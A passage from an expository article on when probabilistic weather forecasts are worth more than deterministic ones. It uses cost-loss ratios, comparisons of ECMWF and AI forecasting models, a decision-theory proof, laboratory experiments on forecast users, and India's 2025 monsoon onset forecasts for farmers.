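Relative value peaks when the cost-loss ratio equals the frequency of the event, and the peak is $H - F$, or 0.56 here. Richardson, in *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, explains that the two defaults cost the same at this ratio, so climatology doesn't help the user choose between them and the forecast can add the most value. As the ratio approaches 0 or 1, one default becomes so cheap that even occasional wrong forecasts cost more than it does.

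### Where the forecaster draws the line

A forecaster who has to choose between "yes" and "no" usually has in mind a probability above which to say "yes". Suppose the forecaster in the example had these probabilities, all reliable.

| Probability | Days | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 |
| 30% | 50 | 15 |
| 12% | 300 | 36 |
| 0.7% | 600 | 4 |

The record above comes from saying "yes" whenever the probability is 30% or more. The forecaster could have chosen a different threshold, and each choice would suit different users.

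| "Yes" if the probability is at least | Days with a "yes" | Misses | Helps if $C/L$ is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 55 | 0.058 and 0.90 |
| 30% | 100 | 40 | 0.044 and 0.60 |
| 12% | 400 | 4 | 0.007 and 0.24 |

No single threshold helps both users. The user with a ratio of 0.02 needs the threshold at 12%. Following that forecast would cost 12$L$, compared with 20$L$ for protecting every day. The user with a ratio of 0.7 needs the threshold at 90%, which would cut the cost from 100$L$ to 90$L$.

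If the forecaster publishes the probabilities, each user can choose their own threshold for protecting. When the chance of the event is $q$, protecting costs $C$ and not protecting costs $qL$ on average, so the user should protect whenever $q$ exceeds $C/L$. Murphy showed in 1977 that, in this model, completely reliable probabilities are worth at least as much as a yes-or-no forecast at every cost-loss ratio.

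Probabilistic forecasts can also lose their value if a user acts at the wrong probability threshold. Richardson calculated the effect using ensemble forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which predicted unusual warmth over Europe six days ahead in January and February 1998. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 who acted at a probability of 10% or more would have received 40% of the value of perfect forecasts. If the same user had waited until the probability passed 50%, the forecasts would have been worth nothing. A 50% threshold suits only users whose precautions cost about half of what they stand to lose, although many people would naturally take "yes" to mean "more likely than not".

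### ECMWF's value curves

A value curve plots relative value against the cost-loss ratio. Richardson drew one for rain forecasts made five days ahead for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. The event being forecast was more than 1 mm of rain in 24 hours. The deterministic forecast was the ensemble's control run, which starts from the centre's best estimate of the current weather.

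The control run gave users with ratios near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts. It gave no benefit to users with ratios below about 0.2 or above about 0.6. By the rule derived above, these limits imply that rain followed roughly 20% of the "no" forecasts and 60% of the "yes" forecasts. The full ensemble was worth more than the control run to every user and helped users across a much wider range of ratios. The control run and the ensemble came from the same forecasting system, so the difference can't be due to a better model.

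Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, compared ECMWF's ensemble with its deterministic run, which had higher resolution but gave no probabilities. They tested forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day over Europe in the summer of 2014. The ensemble still had more value at every cost-loss ratio, both four and six days ahead. The deterministic run had no value for users with high or low ratios, who would have done better by relying on climatology.

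How many real users have ratios outside the helpful range is hard to establish, because few of them publish their costs. The estimates that Richardson collected from earlier studies are all low:

| Decision | Cost-loss ratio |
|---|---|
| Protecting raisins while they dry | 0.03 |
| Protecting orchards | 0.02–0.05 |
| Loading extra fuel on aircraft | 0.01–0.12 |
| Gritting roads in winter | 0.125 |

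All of these ratios are below 0.2, where the control run's rain forecasts began to help. But the lower limit depends on the event, and 1 mm of rain is a common one, so this doesn't show that a deterministic forecast would harm a fruit grower. In the 1998 temperature forecasts, the control run's predictions of 4°C anomalies helped users with ratios between 0.1 and 0.5. Below 0.1, only its predictions of larger and rarer anomalies had any value. A fruit grower with a ratio of 0.03 could therefore benefit from a yes-or-no forecast of a rare hard frost but lose money by following one for ordinary frosts, which are common enough that it may be cheaper to protect the crop every night.

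### AI weather models

Many of the first successful AI weather models were deterministic. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* compared Aardvark Weather, a deterministic AI model, with a 49-member ensemble built from it. The researchers added random variation to two parts of the model and briefly retrained it. They tested both versions on 337 forecasts from 2018.

The test on the global grid covered six variables: temperature near the ground and about 1.5 km up, the east–west and north–south winds near the ground, air pressure at sea level, and the height of a pressure surface about 5.5 km up. A value counted as an event if it fell in the top or bottom tenth of the local climatology. The study also tested forecasts for individual weather stations, including the warm temperatures mentioned in the opening section. The forecasts made one day ahead had positive value for these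 cost-loss ratios.

| Event | Deterministic forecast | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Six variables on the global grid | 0.06–0.56 | 0.01–0.89 |
| Unusual cold at weather stations | 0.05–0.71 | 0.01–0.89 |
| Strong wind at weather stations | 0.08–0.28 | 0.04–0.25 |

The deterministic forecast's range on the grid is close to that of the invented forecaster, whose event was equally common. By day 10, the deterministic forecast's peak value on the grid had fallen to 0.07, so even the user it suited best got almost nothing from it. The ensemble's peak value was 0.32.

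For strong winds, however, users with ratios between 0.25 and 0.28 gained from the deterministic forecast one day ahead but not from the ensemble, and neither forecast had any value from day 7 onward. The researchers also compared the forecasts' peak value at the stations in 176 cases, split by region, variable, type of extreme and lead time. The ensemble was significantly better in 132 cases and significantly worse in seven, all for strong winds in West Africa and the contiguous United States.

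These results overstate the effect of the format, because retraining also improved the model. The ensemble average had errors about 11% smaller than those of the original deterministic forecast. A better test would have compared the ensemble with a single forecast from the retrained model. Even so, an 11% reduction in error probably doesn't account for most of the gap at day 10.

A probabilistic format also can't make up for a model's lack of skill. *MW-Nowcast* compared its new ensemble with three older methods, one deterministic and two ensembles, for predicting heavy rain in the United States. Four and six hours ahead, all three older methods had values close to zero, while the new ensemble was still useful over a wide range of cost-loss ratios. The study chose the best probability threshold for each user after the event, so its scores probably understate the harm that users would have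 suffered by taking the weaker forecasts at face value.

### Decisions about an amount

The generating company from the previous section must promise an amount of energy, so it can't simply follow a yes-or-no forecast. Its critical ratio is 0.2, and on the day in question its forecast had a mean of 100 MWh and a standard deviation of 20 MWh. Suppose that, without a forecast, its output has a mean of 100 MWh and a standard deviation of 25 MWh. How accurate must the forecast be before the company does better by promising the forecast mean than by ignoring the forecast?

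Let $\sigma$ be the climatological standard deviation and $r$ the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. If forecasts and outcomes are normally distributed and each forecast is the true mean given what the forecaster knows, the standard deviation of the errors is $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$. With $\sigma$ = 25 MWh, a correlation of 0.6 would give the company's error standard deviation of 25 × 0.8 = 20 MWh.

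The previous section's formula for normal outcomes puts the cost of acting on the right quantile at $e^{-z^2/2}$ times the cost of acting on the mean, and both costs are proportional to the standard deviation. The company can therefore compare the forecast mean, which has the smaller standard deviation, with the climatological quantile, which has the right margin. The forecast mean costs more when

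$$\sqrt{1-r^2} > e^{-z^2/2}$$

which is the same as

$$r < \sqrt{1-e^{-z^2}}$$

| Critical ratio | Cost of one error ÷ cost of the other | Correlation needed | Share of variance the forecast must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 2 | 0.41 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.71 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.90 | 81% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.97 | 93% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.998 | 99.6% |

A critical ratio below 0.5 requires the same correlation as one equally far above 0.5, so the company needs a correlation of 0.71. When one error costs 19 times as much as the other, a user who acts on the forecast's mean does worse than with no forecast, even if the forecast explains 90% of the variance.

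These are the company's expected daily costs with a forecast that falls short of the required correlation and one that exceeds it.

| Basis of the promise | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Climatological mean | £499 | £499 |
| Climatological 0.2 quantile | £350 | £350 |
| Forecast mean | £399 | £299 |
| Forecast 0.2 quantile | £280 | £210 |

At a correlation of 0.6, promising the forecast mean would cost the company £49 a day more than promising 79 MWh every day, the 0.2 quantile of its past output. But if the company had been promising its average output, switching to the forecast mean would save it £100 a day. The switch multiplies the expected cost by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is never above one, so even a weak forecast of this kind can't do harm compared with promising the average.

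Smet, Termonia and Deckmyn (2012), in *Added economic value of limited area multi-EPS weather forecasting applications*, introduced a relative economic value score for continuous forecasts and used it to compare ensembles over Belgium. On a scale where 0 is the cost of using the baseline and 1 is the cost with perfect forecasts, the company's forecast mean has a value of −0.14 against the climatological quantile and 0.20 against the climatological mean. Both figures are needed to show that the forecast contains useful information but that acting on its mean costs the company more than acting on the climatological quantile.

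The right baseline is what the user would do without the forecast. An operator who has paid shortfall penalties for years has probably learned to promise less than the average, even without calculating a quantile. The climatological quantile is then the more realistic comparison, and a new forecast could do harm by replacing a sensible habit with a best guess. A newcomer who would otherwise promise average output doesn't face this risk, having no such habit to replace. Graham and colleagues found negative values for some deterministic forecasts at the Scottish reservoir they studied, so the problem also occurs in practice.

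The promise that a weak forecast can't do harm against the climatological mean also depends on how the forecaster produced the number. A single run of a weather model usually varies as much as the real weather does, because nothing in the run pulls it towards the average when predictability is low. If the run has the same mean and variance as the outcomes, the standard deviation of its errors is

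$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

At a correlation of 0.6, this is 22.4 MWh, and the company would pay £446 a day if it promised the output the run predicts. Below a correlation of 0.5, the run has larger errors than the climatological mean, so using it does harm. A forecaster can fix this by multiplying the run's departure from the average by $r$, which turns the forecast back into the conditional mean. That correction removes the excess error, but the company still has to work out its margin.

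### Conditions that make harm likely

Extreme cost ratios can make even a skilful forecast costly to use. Probabilities reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) tested several models on extremes of rain, wind speed and upper-air pressure patterns, and the models provided little or no value to users with cost ratios below 0.01.

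One likely reason is the size of the ensembles. With 50 members, the smallest probability above zero is 2%, so a user who should act at 0.5% can't tell a day with a real chance of 0.1% from one with a real chance of 1%. In an idealised calculation for an event that happens 1% of the time, Richardson found that a group of users with mostly low cost-loss ratios could benefit from ensembles of several hundred members. A deterministic forecast is an ensemble of one, and a forecast of "no" is very weak evidence of safety for such users.

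When events are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber hits. Stephenson works through an example in which the event happens on one day in 30 and the user has a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. The odds of a warning are ten times higher before an event than on other days. At the best threshold, the forecaster warns on 8% of event-free days. By Stephenson's formula, the forecaster then catches about half of the events and issues almost three warnings for each event. The user's total cost, including losses, is about 19% lower than if they never protected.

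If the event were rarer than one day in 91 and the odds ratio stayed at ten, no threshold would make the warnings worth following. In general, the number of warnings per event has to be below $H$ divided by $C/L$. Hit rates typically fall towards zero as events become more extreme, which lowers this limit. With a hit rate of 5% and $C/L$ of 0.1, there would have to be fewer than one warning for every two events. Issuing as many warnings as there are events, which might look like good practice, would cost this user more than having no warnings.

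A better model can offset some of the decline. *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026) examined forecasts of the auroral electrojet index, which measures magnetic disturbances at high latitudes. When the threshold for an event rose from 800 to 1,200 nanotesla, the basic model had positive value at fewer and fewer cost-loss ratios. A version that accounted for turbulence in the solar wind remained useful over about the same range of ratios as the threshold rose.

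As skill falls at longer lead times, the range of ratios for which the forecast helps shrinks from both ends. The frequency of the event after a "yes" falls towards its ordinary frequency, and the frequency after a "no" rises towards it. When the two frequencies are equal, the forecast helps nobody. Users with the most extreme ratios stop benefiting first, so a forecast can be harmful to one user at day 3 and still be useful to another at day 7. For decisions about an amount, the forecast starts to do harm at the lead time when the correlation falls below the user's threshold.

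How quickly this happens depends on the problem. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) used AI weather models to decide when an electricity company should send repair crews ahead of a storm. The peak relative value fell only from 0.377 one day ahead to 0.302 five days ahead. But that peak was at a cost-loss ratio of 0.022, close to the frequency of the event, and a company with a different ratio would get less value. The study's estimates of the value in dollars ranged from $4.3 million to $217 million, depending heavily on the assumed cost of lost power. A company that knows its own ratio can avoid that uncertainty by reading its relative value from the curve.

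When precautions are expensive, warnings must be correct more often to be worth following. If protection costs 30% of the loss, more than 30% of the warnings must be followed by the event. Aardvark's deterministic warnings of strong wind at weather stations fell short of this even one day ahead. A user whose precautions are this expensive would save money by ignoring such warnings and accepting the occasional loss.

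That conclusion assumes that the user cares only about average cost. In Stephenson's example, the forecaster should warn on 8% of event-free days to minimize average cost, but on 23% of them to limit the losses in a very bad month. At 23%, the average cost is about the same as if the user never took protective action, but the extra warnings may still be worthwhile for a business that one very bad month could bankrupt.

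Finally, harm often comes from treating the forecast as certain. This is the easiest of these conditions to correct, because a forecast's past record is enough to turn it into rough probabilities. The user in the invented example can read "yes" as a 60% chance and "no" as a 4.4% chance, and ignore the forecast if neither figure would change their decision. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), recommends using past results to convert a single forecast into a full probability distribution, which has more value than a plain "yes" or "no".

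Palmer and Richardson call this "dressing" the forecast. They report that it improved the value of ECMWF's high-resolution run, although the ensemble remained better in the medium range. The generating company can do the same by setting its margin from a record of its own errors, provided its errors are still about as large as those in the record.

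## Why a reliable probabilistic forecast should not do worse, and what that assumes

In most of the comparisons in the previous section, probabilities were worth more than a deterministic forecast, but there were exceptions, such as strong winds in West Africa. In theory there should be no exceptions if five premises hold:

1. Anyone who has the probabilistic forecast can compute the deterministic one from it.
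2. The probabilities are reliable.
3. The probabilistic forecast already takes account of whatever the user knows about the outcome.
4. The user knows the cost of each combination of action and outcome, and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost.
5. The user understands the probabilities well enough to make that choice.

A user with the probabilistic forecast can then work out the deterministic one and act as they would have on that single number. They will act differently only when doing so lowers their expected cost, so their expected cost can't be higher than with the deterministic forecast.

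### The proof

Aitken and colleagues prove this in two steps. They write the proof in terms of payoffs, but it works the same way with costs. Let $F$ be the probabilistic forecast, $d$ the deterministic forecast computed from it, $Y$ the outcome and $c$ the loss function. Let $\delta(F)$ be the action with the lowest expected cost under $F$, and $\delta(d)$ the action the user would take after seeing only $d$. Then

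$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim F}[c(\delta(F), Y)] \le \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim F}[c(\delta(d), Y)]$$

The inequality holds by definition, because $\delta(F)$ has the lowest expected cost of the available actions and $\delta(d)$ is one of them. If the probabilities are reliable, outcomes on the days with forecast $F$ follow $F$, so the two sides are the user's average costs on those days under each action. The inequality holds for every forecast, so it also holds for the average over them.

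The proof works for any distribution and any loss function, but it allows a deterministic forecast to do as well as a probabilistic one. For example, the invented forecaster who said "yes" at a probability of 30% or more served a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.2 as well as the full probabilities would have.

The 1977 result by Murphy for the cost-loss model, mentioned in the previous section, is a special case of this argument.

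David Blackwell proved the general result in 1953. One source of information is at least as good as another for every decision if, and only if, you could produce the second from the first by discarding detail or adding random noise. Aitken and colleagues' proof is the "if" half. The "only if" half matters when the deterministic forecast comes from a different model, such as the high-resolution runs that many flood agencies use for their single value. A user who has only a coarser ensemble can't compute the high-resolution number from it, so the first premise fails. Blackwell's theorem then implies that the deterministic forecast does better in at least one decision problem. That problem may not be one anyone faces, and in Palmer and Richardson's comparison ECMWF's ensemble still did better at every cost-loss ratio. A forecasting centre can restore the premise by including the high-resolution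 run when it calculates its probabilities.

The first premise also fails when the published probability covers only one event. A dam operator who knows only that there is a 30% chance of a wet week can't work out the median inflow, and might well prefer a forecast of the median inflow instead.

### Overconfident probabilities

The hypothetical forecaster in the previous section sorted 1,000 days into four groups with different chances of the event. Suppose the forecaster sorts the days just as well but is overconfident and publishes the square of the correct odds, so odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1.

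| Days | Events | Observed frequency | Published probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 15 | 30% | 16% |
| 300 | 36 | 12% | 1.8% |
| 600 | 4 | 0.7% | 0.005% |

Each user protects when the published probability exceeds their cost-loss ratio. These are their total costs, in units of the loss $L$.

| $C/L$ | Reliable probabilities | Overconfident probabilities | "Yes" at a true 30% or more | Cheaper default |
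|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 12 | 42 | 42 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 44 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.20 | 60 | 65 | 60 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 102.5 | 135 | 100 |

The overconfidence doesn't affect the user with a ratio of 0.5, because it never moves a probability across 50%. The user with a ratio of 0.02 pays more than twice what protecting every day would cost. On 300 days the forecast probability is 1.8%, so this user takes no precautions, and the event occurs on 36 of those days. A deterministic forecaster who said "yes" whenever the true chance was 12% or more would have cut this user's cost to 12$L$.

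The overconfident probabilities do worse than the forecaster who said "yes" at 30% only for cost-loss ratios between 0.16 and 0.30. Murphy similarly showed that unreliable probabilities can be worth less than yes-or-no forecasts or climatology at some ratios. But when he examined real and hypothetical sets of moderately unreliable forecasts, the probabilities kept their advantage at most ratios, if not all. That is reassuring for a typical user, but much less so for one with an extreme ratio, who depends on the forecaster getting very small or very large probabilities right.

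Recalibration corrects this by replacing each published probability with the frequency at which the event followed that forecast in past records. In the example, the event followed 12% of the forecasts of 1.8%, so replacing 1.8% with 12% would bring the cost for the user with a ratio of 0.02 back down to 12$L$. This works completely here because the forecaster still separates risky days from safe ones. If the forecaster had mixed them up, recalibration would make the probabilities reliable but couldn't separate the days again.

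Recalibration also needs a long record. Four events in 600 days are consistent with a true frequency of about 0.2% to 1.7%, so a user with a ratio of 0.01 still couldn't tell whether to protect on those days. And the correction assumes that the forecaster's errors will stay the same.

Aitken and colleagues found that monsoon forecasts from NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physical equations with machine learning, were overconfident. They corrected this by fitting a curve that maps the model's probabilities to observed frequencies. At longer lead times, the corrected forecasts still did worse on some measures than a statistical model that used no weather forecast but had an advantage that recalibration can't provide.

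### What the user already knows

The statistical model accounted for whether the monsoon had already begun. In the opening section's example, this raised the chance of the rains beginning in the week after 26 June from 9% to 42%. These figures imply that the rains start after 26 June in only about 21% of years (9% divided by 42%), and a farmer whose field is still dry on that date knows that this is one of those years.

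A reliable forecast can make its user worse off. The rains begin in that week in 9% of all years and in 42% of years with a late monsoon, so both figures are reliable. Suppose a farmer should prepare the field whenever the chance of the rains beginning in the coming week exceeds 25%. In a late year, a farmer who accepts the 9% forecast will wait, while a neighbour who saw no forecast but knows the local seasons will rightly start work.

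The comparison with a deterministic forecast can fail in the same way. A farmer who hears only that the rains are unlikely next week may treat the forecast as a rough guide and combine it with local knowledge, but might assume that a figure of 9% already includes everything relevant. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it compares two users who each rely on their forecast alone.

A user who knows how the forecaster reached the 9% can correct it by dividing by 21%. Aitken and colleagues show that such users don't need the third premise, because they gain from any new information and lose nothing when the information is old. But few people know exactly what went into a forecast. For users who take the probabilities at face value, the guarantee holds only if the probabilities are reliable and include all the information those users believe they share with the forecaster.

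The researchers therefore combined NeuralGCM and AIFS, an AI model from ECMWF, with the statistical model. They judged the combined forecast by its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened. One week ahead, its score was roughly 15% better than the statistical model's for 2000 to 2024, and some improvement remained four weeks ahead. On data from 1965 to 1978, which they had not used for fitting, the improvement was smaller and extended to three weeks ahead.

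No forecaster can include everything that 38 million farmers know about their own land. This private knowledge does the least damage if forecasters state in the message what the probabilities already take into account, so that users know what to add.

### Costs, risk and other people

The fourth premise may seem to exclude anyone who cares about more than average cost. It doesn't, because the loss function can include a dislike of risk. Aitken and colleagues give the example of a farmer deciding whether to insure against drought, with these incomes:

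| | No insurance | Insurance |
|---|---|---|
| No drought | 100 | 81 |
| Drought | 0 | 16 |

The farmer's utility is the square root of income, so each extra unit of income adds less utility than the one before. Drought happens in 10% of years. Without a forecast, the expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9.0 without insurance and 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5 with it, so the farmer doesn't buy insurance.

Now suppose a reliable forecast rules out drought in 80% of years and gives a 50% chance of it in the rest. In those riskier years, insurance raises expected utility from 5.0 to 6.5, so the farmer buys it. Over all years, expected utility rises from 9.0 to 9.3, while average income falls from 90 to 89.7. The farmer is better off with the forecast, although anyone who looked only at income would conclude that it did harm.

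A neighbour who cares only about average income would want to stay uninsured at a 50% chance of drought, because the average income is 50 without insurance and 48.5 with it. The probability lets both farmers make the right choice. If the forecaster replaced "50%" with "drought" and both farmers believed it, both would insure, which would be right for the first farmer but slightly wrong for the neighbour. If the forecaster wrote "no drought", neither would insure, which would be right for the neighbour but leave the first farmer unprotected.

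Many users don't know their costs exactly, which is a more serious difficulty. Take a user of the invented forecaster's reliable probabilities whose true cost-loss ratio is 0.1. Any guess between 0.007 and 0.12 leads to the right decisions and a total cost of 44$L$. A guess between 0.12 and 0.30 raises the cost to 50$L$, the same as following the forecaster who says "yes" at 30%. With a guess of 0.5 the cost is 60$L$, and the user would have done better with the yes-or-no forecast. Probabilities can therefore do worse for someone who badly misjudges their own costs. But a yes-or-no forecast doesn't avoid the problem, since a forecaster who draws the line at 30% has in effect guessed the costs of every user at once. (A forecaster who knows one user's costs can tailor a single number to them, as the next section discusses.)

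Aitken and colleagues' proof also assumes that a farmer's choice affects nobody else's payoff. This is reasonable for one farmer choosing a planting date. But if millions of farmers respond to a forecast by growing the same drought-tolerant crop, the price of that crop may fall, and they could all end up poorer even though each made the best choice individually.

### Experiments with salt and floodgates

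Green, Kabir and colleagues (2017), a study group for the UK's Environment Agency, warned in *Making Decisions Using Uncertain Forecasts* that more information doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. The proof assumes that reading a distribution takes no effort and causes no confusion, and only experiments on people can test that.

In *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information*, Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006) asked 51 Pennsylvania State University students to run a company that salts roads. Salting cost 1,000 tokens a night. Failing to salt on a freezing night cost 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, depending on the day of the week, so the cost-loss ratio varied from 0.1 to 0.5. Each student played three games of 30 nights, and the researchers paid one dollar per 1,000 tokens for one game chosen at random.

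All the students saw the same temperature forecasts. The researchers told one group only that the error would average about 2°F. A second group received the likely error for each night, and a third received that error and the probability of freezing. The researchers generated the temperatures from the same probabilities as the forecasts, so the forecasts were perfectly reliable.

| Extra information | Students | Expected profit per game (tokens) | Variance of profit (millions) | Actual profit per game (tokens) |
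|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error only | 17 | 14,180 | 46.4 | 14,530 |
| Nightly error | 19 | 15,590 | 32.0 | 14,530 |
| Nightly error and chance of freezing | 15 | 15,840 | 33.8 | 14,690 |

Expected profit measures the quality of each decision using the probabilities at the time, so it excludes luck. It was 10% higher in the group given the nightly error, and 12% higher in the group also given the chance of freezing, than in the third group. Both groups also took less risk. Yet all three groups earned almost the same, because they faced the same 90 nights of weather, and a sample that small can easily hide a 10% difference in the quality of decisions. Organisations that judge a new forecast by one winter's accounts have the same problem.

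The benefit was clearest in the first game and only weakly significant in the third. This is partly because the best strategy and the simple rule of salting whenever the forecast was within 2°F of freezing led to different decisions on six nights in the first game, but on only two in the second and three in the third. Learning or tiredness may also have played a part, but the researchers couldn't separate these effects because every student played the games in the same order. Telling students the chance of freezing added no significant benefit once they knew the nightly error.

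In a floodgate game, the single number misled people more. Ramos, van Andel and Pappenberger (2013), in *Do probabilistic forecasts lead to better decisions?*, analysed the decisions of 98 people at a geosciences conference. Players could pay 2,000 tokens to open a gate and divert a river onto farmland. If they left it closed and the river rose above 3.9 m, the town flooded and they paid 7,000 tokens. In the first six rounds, players saw a forecast level, its likely error and the probability of flooding. They then played the same six cases in a different order, but saw only the forecast level in four of them. The table shows how often players opened the gate in those four cases.

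| Forecast level | Chance of flooding | Opened, with the probability | Opened, with the level only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.81 m | 10% | 6% | 83% |
| 3.71 m | 13% | 7% | 62% |
| 3.58 m | 20% | 24% | 12% |
| 3.52 m | 24% | 44% | 10% |

The lower forecasts were more uncertain, so they carried a higher risk of flooding. Players who saw only the level therefore opened the gate most often when the risk was lowest. With a cost-loss ratio of 2/7, or 29%, the gate should have stayed closed in all four cases.

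In the two remaining cases, with flood probabilities of 48% and 53%, opening the gate had the lower expected cost, and most players opened it in both games. The majority therefore chose the action with the lowest expected cost in all six cases in the first game, when players had the probabilities, and in four in the second, when they did not. If the stated probabilities are correct, the majority's choices had an expected cost of about 8,600 tokens in the first game and 11,100 in the second. Ramos and colleagues judged decisions with hindsight, so they counted only four of the six majority choices in the first game as optimal. They did not count the other two because a flood happened after players left the gate closed at a 20% risk, and none happened after players opened it at a 48% risk.

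Of the 98 players, 72 finished the second game with less money than the first, 14 with more and 12 with the same. The average difference was 3,000 tokens, from a starting sum of 30,000. The design makes it hard to say how much of the difference was due to the probabilities. Everyone had the probabilities in the first game, the second game opened with a flood that may have made players nervous, and the exercise took only 15 minutes. *Uncertainty in flooding predictions* (Flood Forecasting Service, 2013) describes a similar game in which 80 hydrologists also made better decisions with probabilistic data. However, that exercise also left the uncertainty out of the second game, and hydrologists are more comfortable with error bands than most people.

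### Larger experiments and the research as a whole

A game for the general public dealt with both problems. Stephens, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2019), in *The Met Office Weather Game*, analysed the answers of more than 8,000 people who helped an imaginary ice-cream seller choose towns and working hours. The game randomised the order of the questions and the presentation of the forecasts, using seven formats for temperature and nine for rainfall, with deterministic versions as controls. Information about uncertainty greatly improved decisions, and it caused no confusion when it added nothing useful. The players were volunteers with little at stake, so the result is stronger evidence about how people understand forecasts than about how they act when real money is involved.

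Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020) conducted the broadest survey of this research, *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*. They identified 327 studies and scored each on how well it established cause and effect, represented the wider population and applied to weather. They found that simple probabilistic forecasts outperformed deterministic ones in almost all situations. The journal version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (2022), concludes that average people can use probabilities and generally make better decisions with them, if forecasters present them appropriately.

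The figure of 327 overstates the evidence on this question, because many of the studies compare one way of expressing probabilities with another. Ripberger and colleagues cite 15 studies for the claim that people do better with probabilistic forecasts than with deterministic ones. The findings are consistent, but at least eight of these studies share an author, the psychologist Susan Joslyn, so they come from fewer than 15 independent groups. Mylne (2023), in *Communicating Probability Forecasts*, reaches the same conclusion for the UK Met Office but relies heavily on the same review.

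In several surveys, many respondents couldn't explain what a "30% chance of rain" referred to. They generally understood the number but not the event, and some thought it meant rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. Ripberger and colleagues also report that a "moderate" risk worries people more if it has risen from "low" than if it has fallen from "high". Words alone can also mislead, because people take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean a higher probability than a "slight chance" of showers. The review recommends defining the event clearly and putting a number next to any verbal expression.

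*The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* reports an experiment in which participants who received recommendations on what to do did no better than those who received only a deterministic forecast. Uncertainty estimates improved decisions and increased trust in the forecast, and adding recommendations to them brought no further improvement.

According to a summary of related experiments on Grantome, a database of research grants, participants made better decisions when given numerical uncertainty, but their choices still weren't economically optimal. The fifth premise requires only that the probabilities help people more than a single number would, and in nearly all of these experiments they did.

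### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025 India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare tried probabilistic forecasts on a far larger scale, sending 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly forecasts of when the monsoon would start locally. The forecasts used the combined model of Aitken and colleagues. For each grid cell, about 200 km across, the model gave the probability that the rains would begin in each of the next four weeks or later. It defined the start of the rains as the first wet spell not soon followed by a damaging dry spell, because seedlings can die if farmers plant on a false start. The team used focus groups to help design messages that farmers would understand.

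The season was a hard test because the monsoon reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled on 29 May for more than two weeks. The forecasts issued before the rains had a Brier score about 20% better than ordinary climatology. The model was about as accurate as usual, so part of that margin came from climatology doing unusually badly in such an odd year.

Of the 28 grid cells that received forecasts, seven had already met the agricultural definition of onset before the first message arrived. Another five received a single forecast one to three days after onset. The evaluation left these forecasts out because they had nothing to do with the model's skill, but they gave farmers no useful warning.

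The programme showed that a government can produce skilful local probabilities and send them to tens of millions of people. Aitken and colleagues don't report whether the farmers understood the messages, changed their plans or became better off. The programme also didn't compare probabilities with a deterministic message, such as the most likely week. Experiments from elsewhere can't fully answer these questions. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, a review of earlier reviews of risk communication, found a bias towards North America and Europe and towards health.

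Aitken and colleagues explain why even a large randomised trial in 2025 couldn't have measured the average benefit. Suppose a reliable forecast gives an 80% chance of a regional flood, and out of a million farmers, half receive it and take precautions. If the flood doesn't come, the trial will measure precisely what the precautions cost, but not what they would have saved in the four cases out of five when it does come. Adding more farmers doesn't help, because they all share the same weather. To measure the average benefit, researchers have to combine results from many years and regions.

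Aitken and colleagues suggest instead counting the farmers who change a decision. If the forecasts are reliable and include what farmers already know, farmers who understand them will change plans only if they expect to benefit. Decisions are also easier to measure than harvests, which depend on many things besides the forecast. The team chose to forecast monsoon onset partly because earlier research had found that farmers change their decisions after receiving onset forecasts.

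However, this measure assumes the premises that are most in doubt. A farmer who mistook a 42% chance of rain for a promise would also change plans, and the measure would count that as a benefit. Researchers would need to check separately that farmers understood the probabilities. To find out whether the format itself helped, they would also need to send some villages the probabilities and others only the most likely week, and compare their decisions over several seasons.

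## When a single number is enough

Many decisions require a single number. An electricity bid, for example, is one quantity, and Gneiting lists reporting requirements and tradition among the other reasons people ask for a single number. It is also easier to produce and explain than a distribution. Consistent with the proof in the previous section, a deterministic forecast does as well as a probabilistic one in some decisions. In others, it comes so close that a probabilistic forecast may not be worth the extra effort.

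### Certainty equivalence

Suppose that the cost of a decision $x$ when the outcome is $Y$ has the form

$$c(x, Y) = A(x) + Y\,B(x) + D(Y)$$

where $A$, $B$ and $D$ can be any functions. The expected cost is then

$$\mathbb{E}[c(x, Y)] = A(x) + \mathbb{E}[Y]\,B(x) + \mathbb{E}[D(Y)]$$

The mean is the only feature of the forecast distribution that affects the user's choice when the cost of decision $x$ under outcome $Y$ is linear in $Y$, apart from a term that doesn't depend on $x$. That term adds the same amount to the expected cost of every decision. Quadratic cost has this form, because $(x-Y)^2 = x^2 - 2xY + Y^2$, and the only term that isn't linear in $Y$ is $Y^2$, which doesn't involve $x$.

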